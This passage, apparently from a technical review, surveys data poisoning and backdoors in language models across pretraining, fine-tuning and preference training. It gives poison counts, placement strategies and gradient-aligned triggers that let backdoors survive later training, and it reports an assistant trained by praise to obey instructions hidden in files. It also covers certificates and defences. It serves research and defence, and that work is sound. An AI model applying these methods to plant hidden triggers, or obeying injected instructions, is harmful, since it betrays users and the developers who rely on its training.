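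These tests simulated the votes and trained the model once, so the attacker could not respond to changes in the model. A real user could adjust his prompts after each update until the coin toss again gave both answers about equally often. Few studies cover this adaptive case. In its survey of earlier work, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites nine studies of poisoned preferences in fixed datasets but only one of attacks on preferences during online training, by Yang and colleagues (2025). Bose and colleagues have calculated proven limits on the damage, called certificates, for a simple model trained on helpfulness ratings.

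An attacker might also benefit from watching a model that he never poisons. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a personal assistant that learns from its owner's approval. The simulated owner repeatedly asked it to read a file or message and carry out the task described there, and praised it for doing so. Later, an outsider hid a similar instruction in new content, and the owner asked only for a report or summary. Reinforcement learning from the praise raised the rate at which the assistant obeyed such hidden instructions by an average of 3 to 39 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. With a method that stores lessons as written skills, 12 conversations raised the rate for one model from 4.7% to 53.5%.

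The feedback was honest and the outsider had no influence on training, so this is not poisoning. But an outsider who could test the assistant from time to time would know when ordinary use had made it vulnerable. The owner's feedback can also prevent much of the problem. In one test with written skills, the rate fell from 35.8% to 5.8% when the researchers added an equal number of conversations in which the owner praised the assistant for leaving an unrequested task alone.

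## When in its training is a language model most easily poisoned?

Most people who could poison a language model can only contribute examples to one stage of its training, and can't watch it learn or choose the order of its data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly public text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate written answers to instructions. Preference training then teaches it which of two answers people like better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs of answers. Another approach first trains a reward model to score answers, then uses PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

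How well a backdoor works depends more on how many training steps contain poisoned data and on what the model learns afterwards than on the poison's share of the data.

### A few hundred documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, but some of the smaller models had half or double that amount. Among the clean text, they randomly placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

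The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model read an average of about a billion tokens between poisoned documents and the smallest read about 48 million, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in both.

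Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have made up for the longer gaps between poisoned documents. But the attack also worked about equally well when models of the same size trained on four times as much clean text, so adding clean data gave little protection over the range tested. If the same holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to put them. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and a more complicated one might need more examples.

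### Early or late in pretraining

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as pretraining goes on. They took copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. They then trained each copy on batches of only poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At the same learning rate, the backdoor worked well in all three copies after four batches, however much clean text they had seen. But four batches contain about 4,000 examples, so this test could have missed a difference that matters to an attacker with only a few hundred.

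Poison that comes early has more time to fade. When the researchers gave the latest copy five poisoned batches and then went back to clean text, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The backdoor also became more precise: phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set it off right after the poisoning, but this soon became rare. Early poison can therefore be weaker in the finished model but harder to discover by accident.

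A different question is how much a steady supply of poison harms the model's ordinary predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained poison at a constant rate $\varepsilon$. They compared each model with a clean one at the same point in training, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

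$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

If $a=1$, removing half the poison halves the damage, and if $a=2$, it leaves a quarter of it. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training. The value of $a$ started near 1 in both the smaller and the larger models, then fell in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones.

Standard theory predicts $a=2$ for a fully trained model. The slope of the clean loss is zero at its minimum, so if poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. In the earlier example, with A as the clean loss and B as the poison, setting $\varepsilon=1\%$ moves the minimum of the mixture from 1 to 0.922, where A is 0.0030 higher. At 2% the minimum is at 0.849 and A is 0.0114 higher, nearly four times the increase at 1%. But if training stops before reaching the minimum, the slope isn't zero, and the damage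 can be proportional to $\varepsilon$.

Halder and colleagues explain exponents that are not whole numbers by assuming that the loss has many nearly flat directions, in which both clean data and poison move the model slowly. They confirmed the mathematics on a simplified model but acknowledge that applying it to language models depends on unproved assumptions. Their results show that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining, but not when an attacker should act, because the researchers kept the poison rate constant and measured damage to general predictions rather than the effect of a backdoor.

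### At the start, at the end or spread out

The most direct tests of how data order affects poisoning come from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The training data contained ordinary questions with answers, and harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests were paired with refusals, and the other half contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers. They trained the model on the data once, in batches of 32. They spread the harmful requests evenly among the ordinary questions, put them all at the start, or put them all at the end.

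| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Steadily falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | Similarly effective with about 100 poisoned examples or more | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

Poisoning at the start usually failed because the clean fine-tuning that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

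A falling learning rate makes the end of training harder to poison. Suppose the data contain 10,000 examples, the last 200 are 100 poisoned requests and 100 refusals, and the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. The average rate over those 200 examples is then 1% of the starting rate. If they were spread evenly over the whole run, it would be 50%, about fifty times as large. The last values always had the most weight in the earlier running estimate, but its learning rate was constant.

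When the researchers spread the poison evenly, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. At every dataset size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch languages in over 80% of tests. The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, making the learning rate 16 times lower raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90.

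### Why shuffling can help the attacker

Spreading the poison also changes how many training steps contain some of it. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B, starting from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch, and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share of poison per batch, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, however many clean batches came in between. But when poison made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total.

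Their proposed explanation is that the model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data. A batch has 1,024 examples, so a thousand poisoned examples provide about ten steps at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. In plain SGD, to a first approximation, ten poisoned examples push the model equally far whether or not they share a batch, so something else must make separate steps more effective. One possibility is that each new step uses gradients from the updated model. Another is that optimizers such as AdamW rescale large gradients, so that five times as much poison in a batch does not produce five times as large a step.

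The same idea may explain part of the fine-tuning results. Training on 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps. A hundred poisoned examples should appear in about 86 of those steps if they are spread at random, but in only about seven if they are placed at the end with the 100 refusals.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, although they filled only one or two batches in either case. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that fine-tuning on ordinary questions makes the backdoor harder to learn. Poison at the end needed fewer examples when less clean data came before it, which supports their suspicion. The optimizer's memory of past gradients, which is empty at the start, might also matter, but they did not test this.

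A shuffle can therefore help an attacker who supplies data but neither knows nor controls its order. Suppose an attacker uploads 250 documents and the developer trains for 143,000 steps, as in Pythia's pretraining. If the developer shuffles the data, there is about an 80% chance that no two of the documents share a batch, so the model takes 250 separate steps on poisoned data. Some of these steps will probably come late enough that little clean training follows. If the developer instead read the files in their stored order and the attacker's documents were next to each other, all 250 might end up in a single batch, which would be less favourable to the attacker.

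A fixed order is not necessarily safer, though, because an attacker may be able to predict it.

### When clean preference training hides a backdoor

Developers usually train a pretrained or fine-tuned model further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues simulated this for their language-switching backdoors by training the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and such examples are easier to write when the developer knows what that behaviour is.

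A low success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned several stages of training for Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Replacing 2% of the refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers to requests containing a trigger gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the rate close to zero for every model.

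The researchers poisoned the preference data by adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the two attacks add up, and that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in one. The table supports the first conclusion much better than the second. With 2% of the refusals poisoned, the SFT attack alone achieved nothing after DPO, but adding a small amount of DPO poison raised the success rate to 60.8%. Splitting the budget raised the rate from 92.8% to 100%, a difference of 18 of the 250 test prompts. The percentages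 also refer to different datasets, so 0.5% of one plus 1% of the other is not necessarily the same number of examples as 1.5% of either. DPO poison was also very effective alone, so most of the effect came from the later stage.

With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the SFT data and 5% of the preference data, the backdoor worked in the larger models. It failed in the smallest model even when they poisoned 10% of the preference data.

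The likely reason for the difference is that DPO trains on answers someone has already written, including the harmful ones. PPO can only reward answers that the language model itself produces. If the model never gives a harmful answer, even a corrupted reward model has nothing to reward. (For the same reason, the hostile chatbot user described earlier had to get the model to produce false statements before he could vote for them.)

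The PPO objective shows how the stages interact. The language model, $\pi$, should earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the model that SFT produced:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and KL is a measure of the difference between the two models' answers. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

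$$\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO runs, $\beta$ was 0.3. Suppose that when the trigger is present, a poisoned reward model scores every harmful answer 2 points above every refusal. The odds of a harmful answer then rise by a factor of $e^{2/0.3}\approx786$. If the SFT model gave harmful answers once in a million times, the new model would do so about once in 1,300. If SFT poison had already raised the rate to 90%, the new rate would be almost 100%. A clean reward model that scored every refusal 2 points above every harmful answer would reduce the same 90% to about 1%, so training could appear to have removed the backdoor.

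This calculation describes the ideal solution, which real PPO may not reach. It also omits a practical obstacle. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in a million may never produce one during training.

A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can stop them from reinforcing each other. In tests on the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sanderson and colleagues put DPO between SFT and PPO. Clean DPO data largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to survive when the attacker also poisoned the reward model.

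Two attackers who don't coordinate may not help each other. When the SFT and DPO poison used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, but the later DPO trigger was much stronger. With both triggers in the prompt, the model behaved almost as if only the DPO trigger were there. The strong combined results came from using the same trigger in both stages.

### Backdoors designed to survive later training

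The attackers in these experiments did not design the poison to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who trains a model himself and publishes it for others to fine-tune. He can't predict what they will train it on, but he expects them to want the model to stay good at its original task.

If the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor point in similar directions, clean training also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore searches for a trigger that aligns the two gradients as closely as possible. Geiping and colleagues used a similar idea to make poisoned photographs work at any point in training. Because a full gradient has billions of entries, Cui and colleagues compared gradients only at the output of the model's last layer.

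They planted backdoors in small language models while teaching them to judge whether film reviews were positive. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews and afterwards on mathematics and programming, with some clean reviews mixed in. The table shows the attack success rate at the start, after the clean reviews and after the other tasks.

| Trigger | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
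| Fixed rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Optimised for immediate success | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Optimised for aligned gradients | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The second row shows that the backdoor lasted only when the search for a trigger aimed for aligned gradients. Training on mathematics and programming before the clean reviews made little difference, and the final success rate was 98%.

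The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. On the smallest model tested, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.60 for the aligned trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one. Both are positive, so in theory clean training should have strengthened both backdoors, but the ordinary one fell from 100% to 70%. The gradients may have changed during fine-tuning, or the last-layer comparison may not represent the whole model well. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none went through preference training.

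The backdoor was weaker when the later training harmed the original task. When the last stage included no reviews, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on reviews was 81% and the attack success rate fell to 67%. Mixing clean reviews back in, a standard remedy for forgetting called replay, raised accuracy to 88% and the attack success rate back to 100%. A user who replays old data to preserve a useful skill could therefore preserve the backdoor too.

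### When one stage is mostly poison

If a developer trains a model in stages and one supplier provides all the data for a stage, a hostile supplier can poison most of that stage's data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied this case with image classifiers in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. The attacker has no access to the model or to the data for other tasks. He blurs the images in his own task and leaves their labels unchanged, to make the model less accurate, not to plant a backdoor.

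They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. One network trained on all five tasks at once. A second learned the tasks in sequence with Learning without Forgetting, which discourages changes to the network's earlier predictions but stores no old images. A third also learned in sequence but kept a memory of 2,000 clean images. The table gives the final accuracy on the four unpoisoned tasks.

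| Training | Tested on | No poison | Both classes blurred | One class blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | Earlier tasks | 93.4% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| All tasks together | Later tasks | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| In sequence, no memory | Earlier tasks | 62.3% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| In sequence, no memory | Later tasks | 63.9% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| In sequence, with memory | Earlier tasks | 73.9% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
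| In sequence, with memory | Later tasks | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the network trained on all the data together, but spread to tasks the attacker had never touched when it trained on the tasks in sequence without a memory. Blurring only one of the two classes did more damage than blurring both, probably because the network learned to tell the classes apart by the blur instead of by what the images showed.

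The attack needed almost complete control of the images it targeted. In a test on CIFAR-100, blurring every image in half of one task's classes did substantial damage, but blurring 80% of those images did much less. Such control is unrealistic for a large shuffled dataset but possible for a small training stage with one supplier. The developer might not notice the attack, because the validation images usually come from the same supplier and are blurred too, so accuracy on them can look reasonable.

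In these small image classifiers, poisoning the first task did the most damage, unlike most backdoors planted at the start of fine-tuning, which showed the opposite pattern. A backdoor is an added behaviour that later clean training can remove, but a network that starts with bad images may never learn the features it needs for later tasks. However, developers usually have the most control over the first task, so it may also be the hardest to poison. It is not known whether language models would be affected in the same way.

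The memory of clean images protected the other tasks because the network kept training on those images while it learned the poisoned ones. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the replayed reviews were also clean, but the model already contained the backdoor, whose trigger had been chosen so that training on clean reviews would strengthen the backdoor.

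## What can be proved about attackers who act over time?

Experiments can test only the attacks researchers think of. A proof can show that some attack always does at least a certain amount of harm, or that no attack of a stated kind can do more than a certain amount.

### Harm against any learner

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, studies an attacker who alters training data as they arrive. He gets the chance to alter each example with probability $p$, independently of the others. He knows the current example and those the learner has already received, but not those still to come. He may substitute only examples that could really occur, with correct labels, so nobody can prove that any single example is false.

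Suppose he wants the model to get one particular test example wrong. Let $\mu$ be the average loss on that example after clean training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\nu$ be the variance of that loss from one clean training set to another. They prove that some attack raises the average loss to at least

$$\mu+\frac{p\,\nu}{1+p\mu-p}.$$

If the loss is the same for every training set, $\nu$ is zero and the theorem does not guarantee the attacker any gain. For a deterministic classifier that is either right or wrong, $\nu=\mu(1-\mu)$ and the new error rate simplifies to $\mu/(1-p+p\mu)$. With $p=0.1$, an error rate of 10% rises to at least 11.0%.

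The attacker draws candidate replacements from the ordinary data. For each one, he estimates the average final loss if all later data were clean, and he is more likely to reject those with low estimates. This works against any learner, provided he can sample from the data and run the training. The guaranteed increase is small, but an attacker who exploits a particular learner's weaknesses may do much better.

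The same attacker can't prevent learning in general if some available classifier is perfect and the learner chooses any classifier that fits all its data. The altered examples have correct labels, so they never rule out the perfect classifier, and the untouched examples still rule out bad classifiers. With 10,000 examples and $p=0.1$, the chance that fewer than 8,800 are untouched is at most 0.03%.

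This protection can fail if the attacker sees each example before deciding whether to replace it. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that learning can then be impossible, even if every label is correct. For instance, if one kind of example makes up less than a share $p$ of the data, the attacker could use his budget to replace every example of that kind, whereas in the original setting he would have to leave most of them unchanged.

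### When a static certificate fails

In the earlier example with five poisoned values among 100, a static attacker, who chooses before the shuffle, shifts the running estimate by at most 0.50 on average, so 0.50 is a valid certificate against him. But an adaptive attacker, who watches the numbers arrive, can shift it by 4.10. The certificate fails against the adaptive attacker because it averages over a shuffle that he can see.

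A certificate that holds for every possible set of changes doesn't have this weakness. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region that contains every set of parameters the attacker could produce, and updates it after each training step. In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each parameter. If an attacker can change every number by up to 1, the running estimate can be off by at most 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three.

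The method assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed training order, so its certificate doesn't apply if someone reorders the data. It also starts from a known clean dataset, which developers training on a live stream don't have.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that seeing the clean samples first also makes an attacker strictly more powerful when he adds false samples to data used to estimate a probability distribution.

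### Bounding the best possible plan

Bose and colleagues wanted certificates against attackers who respond to the model as it learns. As in the control problem described earlier, the state is the model's parameters $\theta$ and the action is the poisoned example $z$, which reaches the learner with probability $\varepsilon$. Training is then a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of some loss $\ell(\theta)$.

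Finding his best plan is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This one has infinitely many variables, because it assigns a probability to every possible state. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions all give upper bounds on the first. Here, a solution of the dual is a function $\lambda$ that gives each state a score. For any such function, the attacker's long-run average can't exceed

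$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\bigr]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\Bigr\},$$

where $\theta'$ is the next state. In the long run the distribution of states settles down, so the average change in the score is zero. Adding this change to the loss therefore doesn't alter the average, and no average can exceed the maximum. A badly chosen $\lambda$ still gives a valid bound, but a loose one.

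### A certificate for the running estimate

This example again uses the running estimate, with a learning rate of 0.1 and clean numbers that are all 0. At each step, the attacker has a 5% chance of being able to replace the number with any $z$ between −10 and 10. The loss is the squared error, $\theta^2$.

The average of $|\theta'|$ is at most $0.9|\theta|+0.05$, because a poisoned number arrives 5% of the time and moves the estimate by at most 1. In the long run, the average size of the estimate is the same before and after a step, so it can't exceed $0.05/0.1=0.5$.

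The average squared error after one step is

$$0.81\,\theta^2+0.009\,\theta z+0.0005\,z^2\ \le\ 0.81\,\theta^2+0.09\,|\theta|+0.05.$$

This average also stays the same from step to step in the long run, so 0.19 times the average of $\theta^2$ is at most $0.09\times0.5+0.05=0.095$, and the average is at most 0.5. This two-step argument corresponds to a $\lambda$ that combines $\theta^2$ and $|\theta|$. An attacker who always sends 10 achieves exactly 0.5, so the certificate can't be improved, and watching the estimate doesn't help the attacker in this example.

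Bose and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions, so that standard software can find the best one even with many parameters. In the example, the best quadratic gives a bound of 0.64. (Their printed formula for this case seems to have a sign error, because its conditions can't all be true at once. Reversing the sign of one term fixes it.)

Regularisation, a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero, is one possible defence. With a penalty of strength $\sigma$, the update becomes

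$$\theta'=(1-\eta-\eta\sigma)\,\theta+\eta z.$$

At $\sigma=1$, the learner keeps 0.8 of its old estimate instead of 0.9, and the same two steps lower the certificate from 0.5 to 0.19. The loss of accuracy depends on the true mean. If the mean is 5, the estimate settles around 2.5 even without an attack, which is a squared error of 6.25.

A lower learning rate reduces accuracy differently, by making the estimate respond more slowly to real changes. At $\eta=0.01$ without a penalty, the worst squared error falls to 0.27. Lowering the rate further can't bring the error below 0.25, because the attacker can still hold the average estimate at 0.5.

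Bose and colleagues also consider a second defence, adding random noise to every update. In the example, noise equivalent to adding a random number of variance 1 to each $z$ raises the worst squared error by 0.05. Because the update is linear, the noise adds its own error without reducing how far a poisoned number moves the estimate. Noise can only worsen their general certificate for this problem too. Yet they report that suitably shaped noise greatly reduced the error under attack in a simulation with 20 parameters. The noise may have misled the simulated attacker. If he always pushes the estimate further from the true mean, noise may carry it to the other side, making him reverse direction and undo his earlier work. An attacker who kept pushing in one direction would not have this problem, so the simulation is weak evidence for noise as a defence.

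### From simple classifiers to language models

Bose and colleagues choose a classifier's learning rate and penalty by minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate. They don't know the future stream's distribution, so they average over similar tasks. For example, they tuned the settings on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then used those settings for a classifier that tells 1 from 7.

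The classifiers were linear and used 30 features from a pretrained image network. Bose and colleagues poisoned 1–5% of the stream with three kinds of attack, including some that optimised each poisoned example against the current parameters. The resulting loss was always below the certified bound, as it must be if the certificate is correct. The loss from the best possible attack lies somewhere between the measured loss and that bound.

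In the test on helpfulness ratings, the model that predicted the ratings was also linear and used 30 features from a language model. Poorly chosen settings made it vulnerable, according to both the certificate and the attacks. But the certificate doesn't cover the training of the chatbot itself, and it limits only the long-run average loss, so the loss at a particular moment can be higher.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a bound for language models, but only for its own method of adjusting them, which uses user preferences over several rounds. If an attacker controls $m$ of $s$ preferences in each of $b$ rounds, the probability that he changes the final model is at most

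$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

With a million preferences per round and ten rounds, the bound is 8% for ten hostile preferences and 80% for a hundred. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power. As the number of users grows, the attacker needs more hostile preferences to have a real chance, but they make up a smaller share of the total. At a million, a hundred hostile preferences, or 0.01%, are enough to make the guarantee weak.

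### Rare poison and poison that averages out

Hu and Duan also assume that the attacker knows the current model. Their learner trains on a series of $T$ tasks. Their guarantees depend on how often the attacker attacks and whether his changes have a consistent direction.

If the attacker poisons only $K$ of the $T$ tasks, the learner can limit the damage by discarding its last two updates whenever the detection score described earlier is too high. With high probability, the remaining error then shrinks at least as fast as $K^2/T$, however large the attacker's changes are. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the learner therefore needs four times as many total tasks to keep the same bound.

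If the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks, discarding the poisoned tasks would waste too much data. Despite the impossibility result mentioned earlier, the learner can converge if the attacker's changes are bounded and average out to zero, because they behave much like ordinary noise. In the running estimate, for example, an attacker who always sends 10 shifts the average, but one who chooses between 10 and −10 at random does not.

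The convergence proofs assume linear regression, a single true model behind all the tasks, and an attacker who alters only labels. In tests on image classifiers, including a small neural network, the detector found every attack when 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned.

### Dates that limit an attacker's reach

Most certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, but someone who can create a thousand fake accounts may be able to create a million. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If collection ends in December and the poison dates from August to October, the earliness is five months and the duration is three. Within that period, the attacker may add or remove any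 number of examples.

Their defence trains a separate classifier for each month on only the latest $n$ months of data, and the newest $k$ classifiers vote on every prediction. Poison from the last $\tau$ months can affect only the last $\tau$ classifiers. An attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ classifiers, because each month's data are used to train $n$ classifiers.

Suppose there are 24 classifiers, each trained on a different month of data. The oldest 18 classify a headline as politics, and the newest six all assign it to the same other category. An attacker who began 11 months ago could have changed five of the votes for politics, but politics would still win by 13 to 11. An attacker active during any seven of the oldest 18 months could make the other category win by 13 to 11. This prediction is therefore safe against an earliness of 11 months but not against a duration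 of seven.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published from 2012 to 2017. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 one-month classifiers, the vote was provably right for what they call a sizable share of headlines, even under attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. This caused little loss of accuracy. Training each classifier on more months made the guarantee against long attacks much weaker, because each month of data then affects more classifiers. When each one trains on 12 months ($n=12$), an attack lasting one month can affect half of the 24.

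Bose and colleagues describe this attacker as static, but the proof depends only on which classifiers he can reach, so it also holds if he studies each new classifier and adapts. The proof does not cover poison in the pretrained language model that supplied the features for all 24 classifiers.

### If the dates are false

This defence works because an attacker who starts in August can't have put anything into July's data. If the developer shuffled all the months together and trained one model, that limit would no longer protect the model.

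Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker can't set dates directly. If he could backdate examples, he could poison 13 of the 24 monthly datasets in one afternoon and overturn even a unanimous vote. If the developer relies on publication dates, he might not need to forge anything, because the owner of an old web page can edit it and keep its original date. Wang and Feizi also allow dating an example by when the developer first saw it, which the page's owner can't change. An attacker could still delay a clean example by blocking it and submitting it later, but the proof covers this as long as its original and delayed dates both fall within his attack.

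### Learners that make random choices

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the complete training set and one test example, then alters up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. This attacker knows more than one who must act while the data arrive. "Agnostic" means that no available classifier has to be perfect.

Determinism is dangerous in this setting, as an example with a coin shows. A learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict the next one. The best possible error rate is 50%. Suppose the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, and the attacker knows the next toss and can alter 150 of the earlier ones. The number of heads is within 150 of 5,000 in over 99% of samples, so the attacker can almost always make the wrong side the majority and raise the error to nearly 100%. Chornomaz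 and colleagues credit Hanneke and colleagues with proving in 2022 that an attacker can do this to any deterministic learner.

A learner that follows the majority of 67 randomly chosen tosses is much safer. On average, the attacker has altered only one of them, and the error rises to about 60%.

For general classifiers, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that chooses each classifier $h$ with probability proportional to

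$$e^{-t\,L(h)},$$

where $L(h)$ is its error on the training set and $t$ controls how strongly the learner prefers accurate classifiers. Altering a share $\eta$ of the data changes each error by at most $\eta$, so it changes the probabilities only gradually. Let $d$ be the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way, a measure of their flexibility. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier by at most about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do substantially better in general, even with more data.

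The proved constants are too large for most practical uses. With $d=1$, the explicit bound falls below 100% only when fewer than about four examples in a million are poisoned.

The random choices need not be secret if the learner uses them in the right way. With the coin, a learner can calculate the probability $q$ of predicting heads, averaged over all possible samples of 67 tosses. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if the number is below $q$. If the attacker can raise $q$ from 0.5 to at most 0.6, he changes the prediction only when the number falls between those values. He can see from the number whether he will succeed, but seeing it doesn't make success more likely. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be converted this way without weakening its guarantee.

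The original version, which picks 67 tosses, works only if the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones it will pick. If he does, he can alter all 67 and still have 83 changes left. Ordinary shuffled training resembles this version, because anyone who knows the random seed can work out which examples will come last. Converting it to a version that doesn't need secrecy would probably mean training many models to estimate the probability of each prediction.

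### Honest data that react to the model

The table compares the main results.

| Result | What the attacker can do | Guarantee | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Alter each example with probability $p$, keeping labels correct | General learning remains possible, but errors on a chosen example can rise | Learning result needs a perfect classifier |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Alter a limited part of a dataset | Limits on every parameter | Fixed order and starting point |
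| Bose and colleagues | Send bounded poison with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step | Limit on long-run average loss | Means and linear classifiers |
| Hu and Duan | Poison a few tasks, or add bounded noise to many | Error shrinks with more tasks | Linear regression |
| Wang and Feizi | Add or remove any amount of data for a limited time | Prediction stays the same | Reliable dates |
| Chornomaz and colleagues | Alter a share $\eta$ after seeing all the data | Extra error of about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ | A special randomised learner |

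All of these results assume that the attack doesn't change what honest people contribute. This is reasonable for a collection of photographs, but not for a chatbot whose users rate answers shaped by earlier ratings. Honest ratings given after an attack carry later dates, so a vote between monthly models could treat them as clean even though the attack influenced them.

Bose and colleagues calculated certificates only for clean data from a fixed distribution. Their duality argument would still work if the clean examples depended on the current parameters, but applying it would require a model of how users react to each version of the chatbot.

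## How can the training order be protected and checked?

Some certificates assume that the training order is fixed, and others assume that the attacker can't see it. A developer can rely on either assumption only if nobody else can predict or change the shuffle.

### From a seed to a shuffle

Computers usually shuffle with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a long series of random-looking numbers from one starting number, the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, describe the method behind many popular generators:

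$$X_{n+1}=(aX_n+c)\bmod m,$$

where mod $m$ means the remainder after division by $m$. Real generators use an enormous $m$ and scramble the result, but small numbers show the principle. With $a=3$, $c=1$, $m=31$ and a seed of 5, the first four numbers are 16, 18, 24 and 11. If the program attaches them to examples A, B, C and D and sorts by number, the first epoch runs D, A, B, C. The next four numbers are 3, 10, 0 and 1, so the second epoch runs C, D, A, B.

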